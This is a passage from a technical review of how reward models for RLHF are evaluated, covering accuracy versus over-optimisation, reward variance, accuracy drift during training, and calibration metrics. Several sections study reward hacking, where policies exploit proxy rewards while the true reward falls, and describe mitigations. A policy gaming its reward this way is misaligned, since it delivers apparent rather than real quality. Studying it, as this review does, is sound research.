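The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so two proxies with the same $\beta$ move the policy equally far. The exponential gives most of the weight to the proxy's highest-ranked responses. With $\beta=0.1$, the top-ranked response gets about 22,000 times the weight of the bottom-ranked one.

For example, one proxy might reverse the order of the worse half of the responses, while another reverses the order of the better half. Each gets a quarter of all pairs wrong, so both are 75% accurate.

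| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | No errors | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Under strong optimisation, the proxy with errors in the worse half does as well as a perfect one. The other proxy leads to over-optimisation, with gold reward rising a little and then falling almost to its starting level of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a proxy that ranks the top 40% of responses correctly gives nearly the best possible result, even if it misjudges the rest.

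The formula leaves out some common errors because it assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality. A reward model that prefers the longer of two equally good answers breaks this assumption.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by varying the rubrics that served as rewards. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and, in most versions, refined it by looking for what distinguished two responses, which came either from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, or from stronger ones. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics with GRPO. They also measured how often the rubrics agreed with a stronger judge on pairs of weaker responses (from Qwen3-8B-Base) and pairs of better ones (from Qwen3-8B).

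| Rubrics | Accuracy, weaker responses | Accuracy, better responses | Policy's win rate on medical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not refined | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| Refined on one good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| Refined on one excellent pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% |
| Refined on four excellent pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% |
| Refined on four excellent, varied pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 34.4% |

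The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Ties count as errors in the accuracy columns, so some figures are below 50%.

Refining the rubrics with one excellent pair of responses instead of one good pair made them less accurate on weaker responses but more accurate on better ones, and the policy improved. In longer training runs, policies trained on unrefined rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics maintained their performance for much longer.

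The table doesn't isolate the effect of errors among the best responses, though. The average of the two accuracies ranks the five sets of rubrics in the same order as accuracy on better responses does, so overall accuracy could explain the results equally well. The best policy also came from the rubrics that were second best on better responses. The earlier finding by Wen and colleagues gives better support, since accuracy on pairs of a top response and a middling one predicted PPO results best.

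### Errors as random noise

Some loss of quality occurs even if the errors follow no pattern at all. Wen and colleagues work out how much, assuming that the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise:

$$r=r^*+z,\qquad r^*\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_r^2),\quad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

A response with a high proxy score is then partly good and partly lucky. If its proxy score is $c$, its expected gold reward is

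$$\mathbb{E}[r^*\mid r=c]=d\,c,\qquad d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}.$$

When the noise varies as much as the gold reward, $d=0.5$, so a response that the reward model scores 2 has a gold reward of 1 on average. This shortfall is called the regressional Goodhart effect, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

The same noise determines accuracy. For two random responses, the difference in gold reward and the difference in noise are both normal, and the proxy is wrong when the noise outweighs the true difference and points the other way. Wen and colleagues write this probability as an integral and solve it numerically. For normal variables it also has an exact form, which gives

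$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\cos^2(\pi\times\text{accuracy}).$$

At 60% accuracy, only about 10% of the proxy's apparent gain is real. That share rises to 35% at 70% accuracy, 65% at 80% and 90% at 90%. Small differences in accuracy between mediocre reward models therefore matter a lot.

If all errors were like this, equally accurate reward models would give equally good results in best-of-N sampling, because $d$ depends only on accuracy. Gold reward would also never fall, since it would always be a fixed share of the proxy reward. Both predictions failed in some of Wen and colleagues' best-of-N experiments.

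When the gold reward model was trained on unaltered labels, gold reward hardly dropped for any proxy as selection grew stronger, as the noise model predicts. When it was trained with 15% of the labels swapped, gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. Some pairs of gold and proxy models behaved differently despite similar accuracy. The researchers conclude that other kinds of error must be involved, such as errors that depend on the response.

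Scaling may account for part of the mismatch. Wen and colleagues normalised the scores before estimating $d$. If normalising gave both rewards the same standard deviation, the expected ratio would be $\sqrt d$ rather than $d$. At 80% accuracy, that is 81% instead of 65%. But this would shift the whole predicted curve, so it couldn't explain why equally accurate proxies gave different results, or why gold reward fell.

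### The spread of scores

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still teach slowly, if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this with reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often. If the better one scores 1 and the worse one 0, the reward variance is 0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.0001, although the reward model ranks them correctly in both cases. The variance also depends on how often the policy writes each response. If it writes the better one once in a thousand attempts, scores of 1 and 0 give a variance of about 0.001.

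The main theorem concerns $t_\gamma$, the training time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. For policy-gradient training of a language model,

$$t_\gamma\ \ge\ C\left(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer, other things being equal. High variance removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee fast learning.

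The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient, which sets the size of the training steps, is small when the variance is small. A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, so the proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small, which keeps the gradient small for a long time.

The argument is easiest to follow for a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. Take a single prompt, no KL penalty and rewards between −1 and 1, and let $V$ be the variance, with starting value $V_0$. The gradient is never larger than $\sqrt V$, and $V$ itself grows no faster than $V^{3/2}$. Together these limits keep the total movement of the parameters by time $t$ below

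$$-2\log\left(1-\tfrac12\sqrt{V_0}\,t\right).$$

The average reward can't change by more than the parameters move, so a gain of $\gamma$ takes at least

$$t_\gamma\ge\frac{2\,(1-e^{-\gamma/2})}{\sqrt{V_0}}.$$

For a gain of 0.1, the minimum time is about 1 unit if the variance starts at 0.01 and about 10 units if it starts at 0.0001.

According to a second theorem, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily slowly, while some very inaccurate one trains it fast. With ten responses again, suppose one reward model scores them 0.010, 0.009 and so on down to 0.001, in the right order. Another scores the best response 1 and the other nine close to 0, in reverse order. It correctly ranks only the 9 of 45 pairs that include the best response, so its accuracy is 20%. But training with it quickly raises the probability of the best response, whereas training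 with the accurate model hardly changes the policy.

This result is specific to training. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because selection uses only the ranking.

Multiplying all the accurate model's scores by 100 would fix this example, so comparing variance makes sense only when the reward models are on the same scale. Multiplying every score by the same number can't help a reward model whose scores differ widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others. In preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards did not change the researchers' results. They point out that scaling also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples.

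### Six reward models and the true reward

To test the theory, the researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and Pythia-2.8B as the policy. They trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The policy wrote the pairs for between 0% and 100% of the prompts, depending on the reward model. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models.

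The sixth reward model is the gold reward with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the training prompts. This keeps the ranking of responses to each prompt but lowers the variance of the rewards.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
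| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained the policy with RLOO, three times for each reward. Training on the shrunken gold reward raised the true gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward did. Longer training reversed this advantage, because gold reward levelled off sooner with the learned models and sometimes fell. Policies trained on the accurate rewards also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

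Across the six reward models, variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold reward after one epoch. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These figures are weaker evidence for an effect of variance than they seem. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses have a correlation of 0.999, so we can't tell from them which of the two matters. The evidence that variance is a separate cause comes from the shrunken gold reward and the gold reward itself. When the experiment was repeated with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, the correlation for variance was only 0.41, although the combined measure still reached 0.89.

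The training algorithm also matters. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so shrinking all the scores on a prompt leaves the advantages unchanged. RLOO doesn't divide by it, so a reward model built like the sixth one would slow down RLOO but barely slow GRPO. The researchers did run GRPO in other experiments, but with publicly available reward models.

The theorems also assume exact gradients and extremely small steps, and their comparisons between fast and slow reward models apply only to tabular policies. In a real network, the constant $C$ could in principle change enough during training to offset a low variance. The researchers argue from their experiments that this doesn't happen in practice.

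### The match between reward model and policy

Since variance depends on the policy, the best reward model can depend on it too. A third theorem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows this with two excellent responses, A and B. One reward model gives a high score only to A, and the other only to B. A policy that often produces A but almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The result is reversed for a policy that often produces B but almost never A.

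The researchers tested this with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and several Pythia and Llama policies. Which reward model raised the gold reward most depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned. But it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in gold reward, despite its high variance.

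Malik and colleagues found a different kind of dependence in their PPO experiments, where reward models that shared an origin with the policy did better than others with higher benchmark scores. Wen and colleagues, on the other hand, saw little difference when they tested reward models on the trained policy's own responses. Their full comparison covered five sources:

| Source of the test responses | Spearman, best-of-N | Spearman, PPO |
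|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original mix | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Llama 3 8B, the trained policy | 0.644 | 0.648 |

The policy's own responses predicted best-of-N worst and PPO best, though most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between repeated samples.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. All ten reward models in the main experiment by Wen and colleagues started from the same Llama model as the policy, so the experiment can't show what happens when the reward model and policy start from different models. The reward models also differed only in how many randomly chosen labels were wrong. Random label errors probably make a reward model worse at judging responses from any source, so a test on responses from any one source would detect the decline.

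The source of the test responses matters when comparing the five reward models trained for the Pythia policy, because each learned from responses from a different mix of sources. The model trained only on the policy's own pairs is the most accurate of the five on the policy's responses and the least accurate on UltraFeedback, so a benchmark of other models' responses would rank it last. A developer comparing reward models trained on different data therefore has good reason to test them on the policy's responses.

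Neither study explains the result of Malik and colleagues. Their Llama-based reward model picked well among the starting policy's responses, yet PPO with it barely improved the policy. The reward model's scores may have had low variance for this policy, or the model may have become less accurate as the policy changed. Measuring score variance and accuracy during training would help distinguish these explanations.

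### Accuracy during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, April 2026) measured how often a proxy reward model agreed with a gold reward model on the responses the policy produced at each stage of training. The task was summarising Reddit posts. The proxy was built on the same base model as the policy and trained on the starting policy's responses, so it matched the policy as well as a developer could hope for.

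The proxy reward model's accuracy still fell towards 50% as the KL divergence grew under Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward collapsed. High accuracy at the start of training therefore doesn't last, and two reward models that are equally accurate on the starting policy's responses may lose accuracy at different rates.

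Part of the fall in accuracy may be harmless. A trained policy often writes responses that are more alike, and these are harder to rank even for a reward model that is as reliable as before. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their rubric experiments, where accuracy was much lower on pairs of better responses than on pairs of weaker ones.

Ono and colleagues argue that the sign of the advantage matters most, because it decides whether training makes a response more or less likely. If an error moves a bad response above the group's average, training reinforces that response. The share of responses whose advantage had the wrong sign grew steadily during ordinary training.

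One proxy reward model can order more pairs correctly than another and still give more responses the wrong sign, meaning that it scores them on the wrong side of the average. Suppose four responses have gold rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A proxy that scores them 3, 4, 1 and 2 gets two of the six pairs wrong but puts every response on the correct side of the average. A proxy that scores them 4, 2, 3 and 1 gets only one pair wrong but puts the two middle responses on the wrong side.

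Signs don't fully determine how well a proxy trains a policy either. If the four responses are equally likely and the policy is tabular, the first small training step raises the gold reward a third more with the second proxy than with the first. The second proxy's two sign errors do little harm because they affect responses close to the average, and it gives the largest push to the best response. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the size of the reward can matter too.

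Their remedy estimates how easily each sign could flip. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of internal features, $h_j$, by a list of weights. The smallest change in those weights that would flip the sign for response $j$ has size

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert},$$

where $A_j$ is the advantage and $\bar h$ is the average of the features over the group. The method multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, so responses whose sign would flip easily count for less or even in the opposite direction. The setting $\epsilon$ controls how cautious the method is.

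With this change, the proxy's accuracy stayed at around 60% during training. For the Pythia 1B policy, the final summaries beat human-written ones 60.0% of the time according to the gold model, compared with 21.0% under ordinary Dr.GRPO and 15.7% before training. So the same reward model, with the same starting accuracy, barely improved the policy under ordinary Dr.GRPO but improved it greatly with the change.

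The benefit did not appear in every setting. With Qwen2.5 1.5B as the policy, the two methods reached 66.0% and 66.9%. With a very weak KL penalty, gold reward collapsed under both. The gains were largest when the proxy was small or trained on few comparisons, which is also when its initial accuracy is least likely to last.

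## How is calibration measured, and what does it show?

Calibration is how closely the preference probabilities a reward model implies match how often those preferences hold. It applies to comparisons between responses and depends on the size of the score difference, not just on which response scores higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single score is not the probability that a response is correct.

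### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

To draw a reliability diagram, an evaluator groups test comparisons into bins by the reward model's predicted probability, such as 60% to 70%, and plots each bin as a point. The horizontal axis shows the average predicted probability, and the vertical axis shows how often people agreed with the model's prediction. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point below it indicates overconfidence, as when the average prediction is 90% but people agree only 70% of the time.

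The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\bar z_m-\bar p_m\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of comparisons in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of comparisons, $\bar z_m$ is the observed share and $\bar p_m$ is the average stated probability. The best possible value is zero. Suppose a test has 20 comparisons, and the table shows how often people prefer the response that the reward model scores higher.

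| Stated probability | Comparisons | People agree | Observed share | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.10, and the accuracy is 13 out of 20, or 65%.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 if the preference holds and 0 if it doesn't:

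$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-z_i)^2.$$

The Brier score in the example is 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by assigning 50% to every comparison. If the reward model assigned 70% instead of 90% to the second group, its ECE would fall to zero and its Brier score to 0.225. The remaining 0.225 comes from the model's inability to distinguish the comparisons it will get wrong from those it will get right. ECE doesn't measure this, so a model can have an ECE of zero and still be nearly useless.

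### Doubling every score

Doubling every score turns a difference of 1.0 into 2.0, which raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88% but doesn't change the accuracy. In the example with 20 comparisons, doubling the scores raises the ECE from 0.10 to about 0.19, and halving them lowers it to about 0.05.

The simplest way to correct overconfidence is therefore to divide all scores by one constant, which is called temperature scaling. The developer picks the constant that best fits a separate set of comparisons. But one constant can't always correct every prediction. In the example, the 60% predictions are already right and the 90% predictions are too high, so any constant that corrects the 90% predictions makes the 60% predictions too low.

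The strength of the KL penalty, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also calls a temperature, plays a similar role in training. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. Suppose the starting policy writes two responses equally often, their scores differ by 1.0 and the penalty strength is 1. The best policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is then 0.11 nats, and doubling the scores raises it to 0.33 nats. A developer who switches to a reward model with the same accuracy but larger scores may therefore optimise much harder without intending to.

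### Pair order

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. If an evaluator uses the probability that the first response wins, every outcome is a win, so every bin has an observed share of 100%. In the example, the reward model gives the chosen response a probability of 60% six times, 40% four times, 90% seven times and 10% three times. The ECE is then 0.41 instead of 0.10.

This mistake also makes overconfidence look like better calibration. Multiplying all the scores by a huge number would push every probability close to 0 or 1, which would lower the mistaken ECE from 0.41 to 0.35 but raise the correct one from 0.10 to 0.35.

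Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, avoid the problem by entering every pair twice, once with the chosen response first and the outcome 1, and once with the order reversed and the outcome 0. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, does the same. Earlier work used only the probability of the higher-scoring response, as the table above does. Both methods give the same ECE if the bins match, but entering pairs twice makes the diagram cover probabilities from 0 to 1.

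A reward model that gives every response the same score would get a perfect ECE of zero on such a test, because it would predict 50% every time and exactly half of the outcomes would be 1.

### Bins and label noise

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half of the comparisons in the 60–70% bin have a stated probability of 62% and an observed share of 72%, while the other half have 68% and 58%. Both averages are 65%, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE. With bins half as wide, each bin would have a gap of 10 percentage points.

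Narrow bins contain fewer comparisons, so chance produces larger gaps between the stated probability and the observed share, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If the true rate in a bin is 70%, the observed share will differ from it by about 0.07 on average with 25 comparisons, and by about 0.02 with 400. An ECE from JudgeBench's 350 pairs will therefore tend to be higher than one from the 16,038 votes in PPE, even if the reward model is equally well calibrated on both.

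Evaluators also group pairs into bins differently. Wen and colleagues group them by score difference instead of probability. A bin for differences between 0 and 1 covers probabilities from 50% to 73%, while a bin for differences between 4 and 5 covers only 98% to 99%.

Errors in the training labels can improve the ECE. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a growing share of the training pairs from four public datasets. With 30% swapped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. For UltraFeedback, the ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

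Swapped labels pull the predicted probabilities towards 50%. If people prefer a response 90% of the time and 30% of the labels are swapped, the training data will favour it only $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=66\%$ of the time. A model that learns this 66% rate still ranks the pair correctly but is less confident. That helped here because the original models were overconfident, but it would have made a well-calibrated model underconfident.

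How the test obtains its labels matters just as much. Suppose 75% of people prefer the same response in every comparison, and a reward model correctly assigns that response a 75% probability each time. If each label is one person's vote, the model's ECE will be close to zero. If each label is the majority's choice, the model's preferred response will match the label every time and its ECE will be 0.25. A model that correctly predicts the share of people who prefer a response can also have a high ECE on benchmarks with one verified correct answer, such as most of RewardBench 2, because ECE there measures how well the model's confidence matches its chance of finding the right answer.

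### Calibrating uncertainty bounds

A reward model's score may be uncertain because the model was trained on few similar comparisons. The models in *RewardUQ* return an uncertainty estimate $u$ with each score $r$, and *RewardUQ* uses them to build an interval $r\pm\beta u$, where $\beta$ sets the width. The smallest and largest score differences within these intervals give bounds on the preference probability. If two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, each plus or minus 0.4, the difference lies between 0.2 and 1.8, and the probability that the first is preferred lies between 55% and 86%.

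The researchers compared four designs:

| Design | Source of the uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|
| ENS-MLP | disagreement among 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model |
| ENS-LoRA | disagreement among 8 versions of a language model, each fine-tuned with its own small set of extra parameters |
| MCD-DPO | changes in a DPO-trained model's score when parts of its final internal state are randomly switched off, 20 times |
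| BAY-LIN | a probability distribution over the weights of a single output layer on a frozen language model |

The spread of scores across an ensemble can overstate uncertainty because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Suppose one network scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11. They agree completely about the preference, but their scores for each response have a standard deviation of about 7. To prevent this, the researchers add a term to the training loss that keeps scores centred near zero.

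To test the bounds, they define an expected bound calibration error (EBCE):

$$\mathrm{EBCE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(\bar z_m-\bar p_m^{\,\mathrm{upper}},\,0\big),$$

where $\bar p_m^{\,\mathrm{upper}}$ is the average upper bound in bin $m$. If the upper bound is 86% and the observed share is 90%, the gap is 0.04. If the observed share is 80%, there is no penalty. Since every pair also appears in reverse, the error for lower bounds is identical. Bounds of 0% and 100% would get a perfect EBCE, so it has to be read together with a measure that penalises vague bounds.

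For that purpose the researchers call a prediction confident if the two responses' score intervals don't overlap. Their ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{right}}}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{C_{\mathrm{wrong}}}{(1-a)+0.2a},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $C_{\mathrm{right}}$ and $C_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ are the shares of all comparisons that are confidently right and confidently wrong. Suppose a model is 80% accurate, with 40% of comparisons confidently right and 4% confidently wrong. Its score is $0.40/0.84-0.04/0.36\approx0.37$. The 0.2 is the researchers' choice, and a different value could change the order of the models.

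Each design was trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench. BAY-LIN had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored below ENS-MLP when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the design. The two designs with a frozen language model did much better with a Skywork V2 reward model than with an ordinary Qwen3 model, unsurprisingly, since the Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

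Calibration differed less among the designs. For models built on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, every design had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. Across all the experiments, EBCE typically stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for ENS-MLP on Qwen3-32B. The smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 50%, which keeps ECE low even when a model predicts preferences poorly. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence in large models. They did not train policies, so we can't tell from these experiments which uncertainty estimates would help in RLHF.

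### Calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 mostly asks for the best of four responses, so a pairwise ECE doesn't fit it directly. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. The probability that response $i$ is the best of four is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}.$$

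Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The paper's appendix prints the formula with the raw scores instead of their exponentials. That would give 100%, 50%, 0% and −50% here, so the printed formula is presumably shorthand.

Good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration here. Suppose half of all people prefer response A to both B and C, the other half prefer both B and C to A, and B and C are nearly identical. Every pair splits evenly, so a reward model that gives all three the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But it gives each response a 33% chance of being the favourite, when the true figures are 50% for A and 25% each for B and C. Thies and colleagues prove more generally that a model can be calibrated on pairs without being calibrated on full rankings.

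The researchers computed the expected calibration error for the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, using ten bins of equal width. They left out the Ties domain, which can have several correct answers, and two models trained with a different method. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the calibration and accuracy rankings did not match exactly. The link was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for maths and precise instruction following. The researchers suggest that Focus and Safety responses can be partly right, so a model's confidence can vary with their quality, whereas one small slip can make a maths answer wrong.

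Some of this correlation follows from the way the ECE is calculated. All four probabilities for each prompt go into the same calculation. Suppose a reward model always gives its top choice probability $c$, divides the rest equally among the other three, and is right with frequency $a$. The gap is $|c-a|$ for the top choice and a third of that for each of the others, so

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\tfrac14\Big(|c-a|+3\cdot\tfrac{|c-a|}{3}\Big)=\tfrac12|c-a|.$$

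If the scores are so far apart that $c$ is close to 1, the ECE is about half the error rate. A model with 84% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.08 and one with 60% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.20, so the ECE would rank models exactly as accuracy does. How much of the observed correlation this explains depends on how extreme the models' scores are.

Thies and colleagues take the imperfect match as a sign that calibration measures a kind of quality that accuracy does not. The imperfect match shows that the two measures differ, but not that the difference matters for a trained policy. They leave that question to future work.

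### Calibration and policy regret

ECE was close to useless for choosing among the ten reward models that Wen and colleagues trained on different shares of swapped labels. Its rank correlations with policy regret were 0.17 and 0.06, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy on the same five responses per prompt. ECE was also little better than a random choice at finding the best reward model for best-of-N. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.364, compared with about 0.31 for a random choice and 0.648 for accuracy.

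Calibration could have had little effect on the results of this experiment, though. Best-of-N ignores the size of score differences, and the PPO runs had no KL penalty to weigh against the reward. Wen and colleagues repeated PPO with several KL penalties but reported only how well accuracy predicted those results.

The labels also make moderate confidence look like miscalibration. In each bin, the researchers compare the reward model's confidence with how often it agrees with the gold reward model's deterministic ranking. An exact copy of the gold model would agree every time, but if it scored two responses 2.0 and 1.0, its confidence would be only 73%. Because of gaps like this one, of 0.27, even a perfect proxy would have an ECE above zero.

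The swapped labels may have weakened the correlation further. Shen and colleagues found that swapping labels can lower the ECE of an overconfident model while making it less accurate. Among reward models that differ mainly in the number of swapped labels, a lower ECE could therefore indicate either a better or a worse model.

These results don't contradict those of Thies and colleagues, who compared calibration with accuracy across a much more varied set of models and did not measure regret. Together, the findings suggest that a developer who only needs to rank responses should look at accuracy first.

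### When the probabilities matter

Calibration matters when someone acts on the size of a score difference. For example, a developer might let the reward model label a pair only if it is at least 90% confident and send the rest to people. A well-calibrated model would be wrong on at most about 10% of the pairs it labels. If all its scores were doubled, a pair with a true probability of 75% would appear to reach 90%, and the model would label many doubtful pairs that should have gone to people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends an extra calibration step for such uses, including deciding which requests to block for safety.

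Fixed thresholds on scores have the same weakness. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for role-playing and uses them to select more training data. It adds the score gap between two responses to a second measure of confidence, which depends on how well the model predicts each response's text. Pairs whose sum is above a high threshold go straight into the training set, and pairs below a low one are rewritten first. Doubling the scores would double the gap but not the second measure, so different pairs would cross the thresholds.

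Scale also matters when developers combine reward models. Suppose one model scores response A 1.0 higher than response B, and another scores B 0.5 higher than A. Their average favours A. If the second model's scores were ten times as large, it would score B 5.0 higher, and the average would favour B. Putting both models on a calibrated scale prevents the size of their raw scores from deciding the result, but it doesn't show which model is more reliable for a particular prompt.

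Some methods reduce over-optimisation by subtracting the uncertainty from each score, to steer the policy away from responses with uncertain scores. Suppose one response scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.9 and another scores 1.6 with an uncertainty of 0.2. After subtraction, the second leads by 1.4 to 1.1. If the model underestimated both uncertainties by half, the first would lead by 1.55 to 1.5. Ordinary ECE would not reveal this error, because it tests the predicted probabilities and not the uncertainty around them.

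Uncertainty can also guide which comparisons to show people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes choosing comparisons on which plausible versions of the reward model are each confident but disagree, since a person's answer will rule some of them out. In simulated control tasks, this method matched or beat four alternatives on calibration and on how much it learned from each comparison. The policies trained with its reward models were only competitive with the others, so here too, better calibration did not clearly lead to better policies.

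### Other meanings of "calibration"

Researchers use the word "calibration" for several other properties of reward models and policies. Thies and colleagues mention work on whether language models express the right amount of confidence in their answers. They also describe research on training a group of reward functions so that their combined prediction matches the split of opinion among annotators.

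"Calibration" can also mean removing length bias. A developer estimates how much a reward model tends to add for extra length and subtracts it. Suppose a 400-word answer scores 3.0, a 200-word answer scores 2.6, and length alone raises scores by 0.3 per 100 words. Removing the bonus for the extra 200 words lowers the longer answer's score to 2.4, so the shorter one ranks higher. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change rankings and thus accuracy. It doesn't ensure that a score difference of 1.0 corresponds to a 73% preference.

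Calibration can also refer to how well the confidence a policy expresses matches its accuracy. If a reward model scores confident-sounding answers higher whether or not they are correct, training on it can teach the policy to overstate its confidence. Correcting the reward model is meant to improve the policy's calibration. The reward model could have a low ECE throughout if the people who labelled the test also preferred confident answers.

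Calibration can also refer to score gaps between equally good answers, which the Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests. If red and green are equally good answers but their scores differ by 0.5, the reward model implies a 62% preference for the higher-scoring one. This is close to ordinary calibration, but the Ties score compares gaps with each other and not with observed preferences, so doubling every reward score would not change it.

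Even "Brier score" can mean different things. PPE calculates each reward model's Brier score against the ranking of 20 language models, not against individual votes. Athene-RM-70B scores 0.07 this way and agrees with 66.6% of the votes. On individual votes, its Brier score would be at least 0.083. In each of the 33.4% of comparisons it gets wrong, it gives the losing response a probability of at least 50%, so the squared error is at least 0.25.

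## Why are results from different studies hard to compare?

Studies often use the same name for quantities they measure differently. For example, GPT-4o has at least four accuracy scores on JudgeBench, all from the same 350 pairs.

| GPT-4o's score | Judging prompt | Orders shown | Average taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.9% | simple | both | all pairs |
| 56.6% | write an answer first | both | all pairs |
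| 59.8% | write an answer first | both | four subject scores |
| 66.7% | another pairwise prompt | one | all pairs |

The first two scores come from *JudgeBench* itself. The third comes from the report on the Skywork V2 series by Liu and colleagues. Its four subject scores for GPT-4o also average 56.6% when every pair counts equally. The last comes from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 language models as judges and may have used a later version of GPT-4o. None of the four scores is a mistake, but a table comparing one judge's 66.7% with another's 56.6% would mislead readers.

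### Averages, prompts and ties

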